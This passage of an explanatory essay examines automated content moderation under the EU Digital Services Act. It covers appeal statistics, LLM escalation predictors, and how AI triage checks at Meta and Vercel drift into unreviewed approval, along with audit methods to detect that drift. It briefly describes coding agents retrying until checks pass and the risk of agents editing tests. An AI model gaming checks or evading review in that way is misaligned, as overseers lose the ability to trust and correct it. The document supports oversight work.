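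According to the same report, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations in Meta's internal tests. Both figures could be right even if the models removed more harmless posts. Suppose 250 posts in a set break the rules. People catch 200 of them, miss 50 and remove 50 harmless posts, for 100 errors. A model that catches 220, misses 30 and removes 57 harmless posts finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer errors, but it also removes 14% more harmless posts.

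Internal critics told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too quickly, that the models had blocked or hidden harmless content, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejected the criticism. Separate counts of harmless content restricted and harmful content missed would help a good deal to settle the dispute.

Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Those decisions are useful examples because somebody looked at each case a second time, but they leave out posts that nobody contested. The supply of new human decisions will also shrink as models take over the work.

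### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, treats the first decision and the complaint differently. A platform may let a model make the first decision but must disclose that it did so. Under Article 16, anyone can report content they believe is illegal, and the platform must tell them if it used automation to decide on the report. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post or account must give the affected user a statement of reasons that includes any use of automation.

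Article 20 of the DSA lets users complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20(6), in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and prohibits platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means". In effect, users escalate removals to a second tier supervised by staff, and a model can make the final decision only if nobody complains.

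Article 20(6) is much broader than the example Meta gives of what it reserves for people. It covers complaints about single posts as well as closed accounts, so in the EU Meta needs staff involved in both.

The wording does not settle how much the staff must do. It could mean that a person must consider every complaint, or that a person may supervise a batch that a model has largely decided. The SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a different law, suggests looking at how closely the outcome follows the model's recommendation. On that approach, confirming 500 recommendations an hour would be weak evidence of human involvement.

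Large platforms could afford to have a person look at every complaint. They reported outcomes for about 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 755,000 hours, or about 840 full-time reviewers across all those platforms, each working 900 hours in the half-year. Many cases need longer than a minute, and the reviewers would have to cover two dozen official languages. But reviewing complaints would still take far less work than reviewing first decisions. Eight large social networks alone sent 630 million statements of reasons to the EU's public database in the same period, and reviewing those at one minute each would take about 11,700 people.

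### Disclosure and enforcement

The statements of reasons should show who decides. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the 630 million statements with the platforms' summary reports for the same six months and found that the two often did not match. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but labeled no statements as fully automated. Pinterest's statements overwhelmingly described partly automated decisions, while its summary reported very high levels of full automation.

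X labelled nearly all its decisions as free of automation, even though it made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider that implausible. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Some of the difference may come from how the companies fill in the form, so the labels alone don't establish that X relied on people and TikTok on machines.

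Regulators have so far concentrated on whether users can report and complain at all. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* says they give Facebook and Instagram users easy access to reporting and complaint systems. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) adds that Meta has four months to comply, and that users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

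Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is investigating X under Article 20. It wants to know whether users can appeal when X refuses to remove something they reported, whether X tells them the outcome, and whether the complaint system is easy to use. In Germany, heise online's *DSA Report* counts 26 new national proceedings in 2025, compared with four by the end of 2024. The proceedings focus particularly on Articles 16 and 17. In one case, the provider corrected its internal complaint process soon after the regulator opened proceedings.

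In December 2025, the EU issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for breaching other duties related to transparency. The breaches included a misleading blue checkmark and an inadequate advertising archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, asked about automated complaint decisions and how the Commission reviews and enforces Articles 16(6) and 20(6). MLex's *Very large platforms' user reporting actively monitored, EU commission says* (2026) reports that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, replied by pointing to the actions against Meta and X and said that the Commission was monitoring the platforms closely. These actions may make it easier to complain, but they do not establish whether a person or a model decides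 the complaint. A regulator could find that out by following a few complaints through the system, as in the four-item trace, and checking how long reviewers spend and how often they depart from the model's recommendation.

### What 45 million complaints can show

Platforms now publish complaint figures in a common format. The first reports in this format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Each report contains a set of data files. In Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for example, the seventh file covers appeals and repeat offenders.

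*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up that table across the very large platforms for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Users or others took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, which decided 7,770 of them and ruled against the platform in 6,641, or 85.5%. The totals are one author's calculation from the platforms' official filings, not a Commission statistic. They exclude 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which did not disclose the outcomes.

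The European Commission's totals cover other periods and platforms. *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed since the DSA began to apply. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The later figure of 85.5% covers more platforms, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that decisions got worse.

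The 39.1% covers only decisions that people chose to contest, so it is not the share of all moderation decisions that are wrong. In the following example, two invented platforms have the same reversal rate, and the second review is always right.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrongful removals that authors contest | 10,000 | 20,000 |
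| Correct removals that authors contest | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of complaints reversed | 40% | 40% |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 2% | 20% |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes, but its users are less likely to complain about them. They may not know how to complain, may not think it worth the trouble, or may fear a penalty. YouTube alone suspended users 1.5 million times for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded.

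Reversal rates range from 9.6% at YouTube to 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. A low rate could come from accurate first decisions or from a second review that repeats the first one's mistakes. A high rate at a marketplace may partly reflect sellers who supplied a missing document after the removal, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable given the information available at the time.

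The complaint figures can still give a rough lower limit on wrongful removals. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, equal to about 2.8% of the 259 million or so actions its summary report lists as taken on its own initiative for breaches of its rules. The true share of mistakes would be higher if some wronged users never complained. But the public database lists only 169 million such actions, which would raise the figure to 4.2%, and some complaints will have concerned other kinds of decision or earlier months.

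Outside disputes are an even more selective sample, at roughly one for every 3,000 complaints decided. Users have to persist after losing the first complaint and know that the dispute bodies exist, and the body has to accept the case. Dawn reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. Just over 3,300 were within its scope, and it had issued around 1,500 decisions. The centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes because YouTube supplied no content. An 85.5% loss rate is good evidence that internal review leaves many serious mistakes uncorrected, but very weak evidence of how common they are among ordinary removals.

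### Posts that platforms wrongly leave up

Complaints are a much poorer guide to posts that were wrongly left up. Users can sometimes contest a decision to leave a post up, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* notes that outside bodies can hear such cases. But somebody first has to see the post, recognise the problem and report it, and people fooled by a scam rarely report it.

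Arimont cites an investigation by HateAid, a German organisation, which found that platforms had removed only 57% of the content it reported as illegal, even after it had used every available remedy. HateAid's success rate on internal complaints against refusals to remove content fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. These figures are not a general miss rate, because HateAid chose the posts and judged them illegal itself. But they cover only complaints about posts left up, which complaint totals combine with complaints about removals. A platform could reject nearly all complaints about posts it left up and still have a high combined reversal rate if it accepted many complaints about removals.

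In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission concludes that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram produced billions of impressions in the EU. According to the Commission, Meta did not do enough to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk, and gave users inadequate tools to report them. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still respond. Against that scale, the 5,000 login scams a day that Meta's new system stopped may be real progress on a small part of the problem.

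Platforms report their models' accuracy. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook gave its automated moderation an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. Taken literally, the recall figure means that the system missed 48% of violations.

Accuracy can still round to 100% because most posts are harmless. Suppose that 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. A model with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 harmless posts. That makes 502 mistakes in a million posts, or 99.95% accuracy.

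Instagram reported a recall of 73%, Snapchat reported 95%, and YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. YouTube's 0.15% almost certainly doesn't measure the same thing as Snapchat's 95%, so these figures can't reliably rank the platforms. A platform also can't know its recall without estimating how many bad posts it has missed.

A pass audit of the posts left up would directly estimate how many violations moderators missed. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten violations, enough for a rough estimate. Sampling popular posts more heavily would measure how often people see harmful content, which usually matters more than how many harmful posts exist.

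### Learning when to escalate

A platform whose moderators can't read every post needs a good way to choose which ones they read. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict was correct. If the verdict looks unreliable, the system sends the post to a person.

The second model receives the probabilities that the language model assigned to the possible answers, including the gap between the top two, and the confidence that the language model stated in words or numbers. It also uses whether the language model declined to choose because evidence was missing or because the policy did not cover the case. The platform can send a post with missing evidence to a senior reviewer and refer an unclear policy to the people who write it. Bachar and colleagues also had the language model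 reason step by step, but this made it more confident without making its confidence more reliable.

The study tested the method on 1,680 English texts covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. It compared the method with simpler scores based only on the answer probabilities. On the texts, the best simple score for GPT-4o mini sent 331 of about 900 test verdicts to people. The new method sent 148 and, by the study's cost measure, cut costs by 71%, from $132 to $38.

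The cost formula overstates the saving because it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds the loss from every error missed, but also subtracts the loss avoided for every error caught. Suppose an error costs $1 and a review costs 64 cents, the ratio used in the study. Catching one error reduces the platform's real cost from $1 to 64 cents, but the formula gives a cost of minus 36 cents.

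The costs can be recalculated from the published accuracy scores. Of the 150 wrong verdicts in the test, the simple score caught 117 and the new method caught 105. At $1 for each missed error and 64 cents for each review, the simple score costs about $245 and the new method about $140. Accepting every GPT-4o mini verdict without review would cost $150. The new method is still much cheaper than the simple score, but it saves only about 7% compared with using no reviewers.

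Some of the improvement also comes from where the thresholds were set, since a simple score that costs more than doing nothing clearly leads to too many escalations. A fairer comparison is how often each method ranks a correct verdict as more reliable than a wrong one. On the texts, this rose from 84% to 93% for GPT-4o mini but barely changed for GPT-4o, from 90.5% to 90.6%. Results on the videos were mixed, with a clear gain for GPT-4o mini and a fall from 75% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All the language models in the study are from earlier generations, so a platform would have to repeat the test on its own models.

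The costs assigned to errors and reviews matter even more than the method. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the business a platform loses when users leave. At their ratio of review cost to error cost, paying a perfect reviewer is worthwhile only if the language model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. That may be reasonable for a video that shows cigarettes, but the harm from a threat of violence could be thousands of times greater than the cost of a review.

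The study also applies the same penalty to removing a post wrongly as to leaving a harmful one up. A platform could adapt the method by setting a separate penalty for each error and training the second model on a random sample of posts, including ones that nobody reported. Training only on appeals would mostly cover the mistakes that the posts' authors notice.

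## How triage turns into approval, and how to detect it

A triage check can gain the authority to accept items even if nobody decides to give it that authority. A team installs the check to sort items and leaves the final decision to people. A year later the settings have hardly changed, but most items take effect because the check didn't flag them. Tracing a few items through the stack would reveal this, but the arrangement can change again the following week. Between traces, a team can watch for signs of the usual ways triage turns into approval.

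### Seven routes

Triage most simply turns into approval when people start to read silence as a pass. A check that only reports problems produces no output for a good item, but it also produces none if it crashed or never received the item. This failure shows up as a gap between the number of items that took effect and the number of recorded verdicts. In the running example, if 9,415 unflagged items took effect but the log holds only 9,200 explicit passes, 215 items took effect without one. The remedy is to require an explicit pass for the exact version of the item and to hold anything that lacks one. Silence from human reviewers needs the same treatment. Meta's RADAR lands bots' changes after a delay unless somebody rejects them, so its operators would need to know how many of those changes anybody opened.

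When reviewers fall behind, a time limit that accepts unread items lets flagged items through without review. In the running example, reviewers can read 600 flagged items a day and the triage check flags 585. If volume then grows by 51%, as changes per developer did at Meta, the check flags about 883 and reviewers leave 283 unread. About 44 bad items that triage correctly flagged then take effect each day, even though nobody has changed a setting. The signs are a rising share of items accepted by default and a growing age for the oldest item in the queue. Holding overdue items until they are reviewed prevents this, but the backlog will put pressure on the team to drop the rule, so it also helps to cap how many items each producer can submit.

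Reviewers may also copy the triage verdict, as the labelling experiments described earlier suggest. When they do, they reverse fewer verdicts and spend less time on each, but both changes could also mean that triage has improved and left them less to correct. Planting items with wrong triage verdicts can distinguish the two explanations, since a reviewer who still reads carefully will catch them. The best remedy is to hide the triage verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. Sending people fewer requests may also help. Meta executives told Axios that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve reflexively, so Muse asks only about more sensitive actions (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

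Teams often loosen thresholds after a few months without a serious incident, though this is weak evidence that loosening is safe. Suppose bad items cause a serious incident about once every ten months. A three-month period will then pass without one 74% of the time. If the team loosens the threshold and incidents become twice as frequent, this will still happen 55% of the time, and the team may take it as a reason to loosen the threshold again. Adams and colleagues suggest that organisations can start with conservative thresholds and relax them as their confidence grows, as Meta did with RADAR. That is reasonable if the confidence comes from checking the newly admitted items. The sign of trouble is a series of threshold changes that all go in one direction and were made without such checks. One remedy is to make each change expire unless an audit of the new items supports it.

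The low-risk category can grow while the threshold stays the same. Meta built its risk score to let safe changes through during code freezes, periods when a team stops most changes. Adams and colleagues report that about 20 features now use the score, and describe a shift from warning reviewers about risky changes to automating decisions about safe ones. The score may be good enough for all of these uses, but a miss rate that is harmless when the score only warns reviewers can be unacceptable when it is used to approve changes. A team should investigate when the share of changes rated low-risk rises but the work itself hasn't changed. It can define the category by a fixed list and require separate evidence for each addition.

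Producers learn to pass the triage check. A developer may split a risky change into two small ones, and a coding agent may try again after failing. Meta's agent for routine code changes retries when a build, a test or an automated code check fails. Much of that retrying fixes real faults, so a rising pass rate alone is not suspicious. It becomes suspicious when audits find no improvement in the items that pass, or when items cluster just inside a limit. At Vercel, where 100 changed files make a pull request high-risk, a sudden increase in pull requests with 98 or 99 files would be worth investigating. The team can count attempts, send items with many attempts to the final check, and keep some tests where the producer can't see or edit them. Meta excludes agent tasks with "test" in their names from automatic landing, so that agents do not change the test infrastructure without human oversight.

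Finally, reviewers lose the practice they need to overrule the check. Code review teaches people how the code works, and Adams and colleagues warn that automation could reduce this learning. They found the trade-off favourable so far but acknowledge that this may change as automation covers more. Staff cuts can have the same effect faster. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), Meta employees describe "skeleton teams" of moderators with two-thirds or half their former staff, and other teams that no longer exist. Meta rejects the claim that its moderation is dysfunctional. One sign of lost practice is that only a few people have overruled the check in the past quarter. Giving every reviewer a regular share of unflagged items keeps them in practice, and their reviews of those items can also serve as an audit.

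### Meta's product risk reviews

Outsiders find it hard to tell which of these routes a company has taken, and Meta's risk reviews are an example. Meta reviews features for privacy, safety and security problems before launching them. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* reported in 2025, from internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. People had previously carried out nearly all of them, and an update could not reach billions of users until reviewers approved it.

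Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then checks for itself that it has met the requirements before it launches. People still review some projects, including those with new risks, but no longer by default. According to NPR, the product teams decide when to ask for a human review.

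Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for novel and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions on projects that people did not assess. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further and told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He confirmed that Meta uses the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the software applies rules that people wrote in advance and sends a person anything it flags or the rules don't cover.

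Both accounts could be accurate. If people write a rule about deleting data and software only applies it, those people have made the decision. But the software also has to work out which rules apply to a project, and it relies on answers from the team that wants to launch it. If the team leaves out a risk, the software may not flag the project, and then no reviewer will see it. In Sherman's example, a person still does a final review after the software applies the rules. The documents NPR obtained describe a process in which most projects would not get that review.

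The 90% plan and Meta's reply can both be right only if about nine in ten assessments are low-risk. That is plausible if most updates are trivial, but the plan covers sensitive areas. IAPP lists privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security as the starting areas, and Sherman expected accessibility, intellectual property and copyright to follow. A change to a button in a teenager's account may well be low-risk even though youth protection as a whole isn't, so what matters is how the process sorts individual projects.

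In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), drawing on The New York Times, says AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them later, but people would still review high or novel risks. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* cautions that the leaked memo mentioned automated processes, not AI, and that one memo could not support broad conclusions about machines replacing compliance staff.

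Meta's own description in March 2026 was less cautious about AI. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, describes a programme "with AI at its core" that handles tens of thousands of reviews a year. In most cases, Protti writes, AI does "a first pass" while experts are "double checking for accuracy". This could mean that an expert checks every result before launch, which gives the AI only triage authority, or that experts check a sample afterwards, in which case most launches go ahead on the AI's output and the product team's word. The stated goal of making manual processes "the fallback — not the default" fits the second reading better but does not confirm it.

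| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Product teams fill in a questionnaire and get an instant decision | Internal documents seen by NPR, and Sherman's confirmation |
| Manual review is no longer the default | The same documents, and Protti's stated goal |
| Only low-risk decisions are automated | Meta's statement, with no published definition or error rate |
| Product teams will treat the questionnaire as box-checking | A former Meta director's experience of earlier self-assessments |
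| More harmful features will reach users | Predictions by current and former employees |
| AI cannot accurately assess such risks | An argument by the privacy group EPIC |

The critics' claims in the last three rows are inferences, though some have a sound basis. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that product managers are mostly not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch. Product managers therefore have a reason to answer the questionnaire optimistically, though this doesn't establish that any do. EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety* makes the broader claim about AI's abilities, which is too sweeping to accept without measured error rates. Nobody has published those rates, or the rate at which the old human reviews missed problems.

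A later incident is relevant to the step where teams verify their own compliance. In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported that, according to Meta's chief technology officer, the program's implementation had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review. The incident shows that a review can set suitable standards and still fail to protect anyone if nobody independent checks the finished product. It is not evidence against automated review, since a product team can fail to meet a human reviewer's requirements just as easily.

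Meta's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, requires independent privacy audits every other year until 2039. The agency's role is in dispute. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November 2026 a lawyer for Meta argued that a federal court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. Meta could answer its critics more directly if it published how many projects it samples in its internal audits of automated decisions, how it picks them and what it finds.

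### Verification bias

Suppose a team gives a final check only to the items that triage flags. In the running example, reviewers would confirm 90 bad items among the 585 flagged, so the team would learn that about 15% of flags are correct. But it couldn't work out the miss rate, because reviewers would see the same 90 bad items whether triage had missed 10, 90 or 810 others, which would be miss rates of 10%, 50% and 90%.

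A triage check can look better at catching bad items than it is because of what statisticians call *verification bias*, which arises when a test's result determines which cases get verified. Suppose triage catches 90 of 100 bad items, and of the 10 it misses, 2 cause visible incidents and 8 go unnoticed. The team knows of only 92 bad items, so it calculates a recall of 98% when the true figure is 90%.

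A team can even mistake worse triage for progress. If it switches to the earlier threshold tuned to avoid false alarms, the share of correct flags rises from 15% to two thirds, and reviewers will be pleased because they waste less time. But they can't tell from the flagged items that triage now misses 80 of the 100 bad items.

Most AI oversight has no equivalent of interval cancers, because a wrong payment or an unexploited security hole may never be noticed. The team has to look for missed items itself by running a pass audit on a random sample of what triage let through.

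### The rule of three

If a pass audit finds no bad items, the team will want to know how many could remain among the items it did not read.

Let p be the true share of bad items among everything that triage passed. The chance that one randomly chosen item is good is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all good is close to:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a clean sample would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so the upper limit is the p that solves:

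(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore np ≈ 3, and the upper limit is:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. With no failures in n random items, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The running example has 9,415 unflagged items. The table shows what a clean sample of each size would rule out. The last column is 90 divided by the sum of 90 and the number of bad items triage may have missed, assuming it caught 90.

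| Clean sample | Upper limit on the share that is bad | Bad items that may remain | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 94 | 49% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 19 | 83% |
| 2,825 | 0.11% | 10 | 90% |

An audit of 300 items can find nothing even if the triage check misses half of all bad items. A team with that result would probably report that triage was working well. At $20 a review, auditing 300 items costs $6,000, auditing 1,500 costs $30,000, and reading all 9,415 costs $188,300.

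The last row of the table is nearly useless in practice. If triage misses 10 items, a random sample of 2,825 will include at least one of them about 97% of the time. An audit of that size will usually find a miss even when the check is good, so the team needs a way to use audits that find misses.

One find in 300 suggests about 31 bad items among the 9,415, but the upper limit is about 149. A single small audit is therefore too noisy to guide decisions, and it is better to pool several. If the team audits 300 items from each of ten similar batches and finds 3 bad ones among the 3,000, the estimate is about 9 missed items per batch, with a plausible range of about 2 to 28. Triage's recall is then probably between 77% and 98%. Pooling works only if the check, the threshold and the mix of items have stayed roughly the same, so the team needs to start a new pool after the model is upgraded.

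The rule of three also holds only if the auditor catches every bad item in the sample. If the auditor catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles, and a clean sample of 1,500 allows for up to 38 bad items instead of 19. If the auditor catches only 13.6%, as the testers did with dangerous commands, a clean sample of 300 allows for nearly 700. A pass audit should use the best check the team has, even one much too slow for everyday use.

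### Sampling more heavily where the risk is higher

A simple random sample consists mostly of items that are almost certainly fine. In the running example, a random sample of 300 unflagged items contains only 0.3 bad ones on average. Suppose that 915 of the 9,415 unflagged items touch payments or permissions and contain 8 of the 10 bad ones, while the other 8,500 contain 2. If auditors read 250 items from the first group and 50 from the second, they will find about 2.2 bad items on average, about seven times as many for the same work.

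The team then has to weight the results. Each of the 250 risky items stands for 3.66 items in its group, so finding two bad ones gives an estimate of about 7, close to the true 8. If the team instead applied the raw rate of 2 in 300 to everything, it would estimate 63 bad items.

The drawback is that the audit provides very little information about the larger group. Finding no errors in a sample of 50 from the 8,500 items leaves an upper limit of 6% on the error rate, or 510 bad items. Reading 150 from each group would lower that limit to 170 bad items if those were also clean, but would find fewer of the bad payments. A team that wants to find and fix errors should concentrate on the risky group, but one that wants to justify automatic approval for the other 8,500 has to sample those heavily as well.

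It makes more sense to define the risky group by facts that the check does not estimate than by the triage score. Such facts include the size of a payment, the system a change touches and how recently the author joined. Items just below the threshold are more likely to be bad, but the bad items that the check misses completely have the lowest scores, so a group defined by score would leave them out. It also makes sense to keep some purely random sampling everywhere.

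### Planting known bad items

Because real bad items are rare, a team can estimate triage's recall more quickly by planting some. If it plants 100 bad items and triage flags 90, the true recall on such items is probably between 82% and 95%. A pass audit would need thousands of reviews to estimate recall that precisely.

The team can plant items at the start to measure triage, or after triage with a wrong "low-risk" verdict attached to measure whether reviewers still judge the items independently. Counting how many items planted at the start get past every check measures the miss rate of the whole stack, without assuming that the checks fail independently. The software should stop planted items just before they take effect.

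Planted items test only for faults that somebody has thought of. A team that plants only leaked passwords and missing permission checks will learn nothing about a fault no one has imagined, but a random audit might find one. The team can then turn each unexpected fault from the audit into a new family of planted items. It should retire old items before producers or reviewers learn to recognise them, and keep planted items out of the triage model's training data.

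Planted items may also overstate how well reviewers normally perform. If planting raises the share of bad items in the queue from 1% to 5%, reviewers may become more alert than usual. Planting at a low rate over a long period avoids most of this, but the team waits longer for a result.

### Choosing an outcome measure

Many teams skip audits and rely on tracking what happens after items take effect. That can work if the harm would show up in whatever the team counts, but a revert count, like the one in Vercel's trial, misses many kinds of harm. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that faster reviews don't show that the reviews prevented defects, and that when several changes land close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused an incident.

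A team can test a proposed measure by taking five past harms and checking when the measure would have changed. If it would have missed three of them, a chart that shows no change isn't reassuring. The team can then follow a random sample of accepted items for longer, for example by having a security specialist re-examine them after 90 days.

The choice of denominator also affects whether incidents appear to be rising or falling. According to InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, changes to Meta's internal code grew by 220% in a year, while the number of new or updated features that reached users grew by only 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%, and the time staff spent fixing them rose by 70%. If these figures cover the same period, a manager could truthfully report that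 incidents fell by 56% per code change, rose by about 3% per feature, or rose by 40% in total.

People who use a company's products suffer from the total number of incidents. The rate of incidents per change is useful for judging a check, but it can fall simply because agents produce many trivial changes. None of these figures links the extra incidents to RADAR or to the automated risk reviews, and incidents at a company this large have many other possible causes.

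### A monitoring sheet

A team can monitor most of the seven routes by reviewing four measures every week. The limits below suit the running example, and a team with different volumes or losses would need to set its own.

| Measure | How to count it | Limit for withdrawing acceptance authority |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of triage verdicts that reviewers reverse, with ordinary and planted items kept apart | Reviewers catch 16 or fewer of the last 20 planted items that carry a wrong verdict |
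| Review time | Share of reviews too short for anyone to have read the item | More than 10% in a week |
| Share accepted by default | Items that took effect without an explicit pass | Any high-risk item, or more than 0.5% of the others |
| Audit results | Bad items in the latest 1,500 random passes | Five bad items, or one that caused severe harm |

The ordinary override rate has no limit because both a fall and a rise can have innocent causes. The limit for planted items is easier to justify, because reviewers who catch 95% of them will hit it only about 2% of the time, while reviewers whose catch rate has dropped to 70% will hit it about 89% of the time. The audit limit is five or more bad items in 1,500 passes. Triage that still has 90% recall will reach it about 2% of the time, compared with about 90% if recall has fallen to 50%. Because the team checks these limits every week, it should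 expect an occasional false alarm over a year.

It should set these limits before it grants acceptance authority, because afterwards deadlines and launches will create pressure to loosen them. The limits also have to be tight enough to catch a problem. Vercel's limit for stopping its trial was a revert rate of about 5%, thirteen times the rate for the low-risk changes that people reviewed, so a large rise in reverts among the unreviewed ones would not have reached it.

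When a measure crosses its limit, the triage check should go back to sorting, rejecting and escalating, and unflagged items should wait for the final check. Someone who isn't responsible for delivery dates should have the power to order this change. In the running example, the change would add 9,415 items to the reviewers' queue, which would be impossible to review if the company had already let most of the reviewers go. The team therefore needs spare review capacity or permission to slow the producers down.

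Withdrawing authority from one category at a time makes this more manageable. Meta can pause RADAR for a single use that has triggered a safety incident, and can block one preset agent task while allowing another that makes the same kind of edit. But each category then needs its own audit sample, and 1,500 passes spread over ten categories give only 150 for each.

Restoring the authority should require new evidence. Besides 60 days without a production incident, RADAR requires a minimum number of landed changes from an agent's task. This is sensible because a task that has barely run will also have a clean record. If the minimum were 300, then by the rule of three, a task with 300 clean changes could still cause incidents in 1% of its changes. At RADAR's highest limit of 2,000 changes a day, that would be 20 incidents a day. It is safer to restore authority at a low daily limit and raise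 the limit only as the clean record grows.
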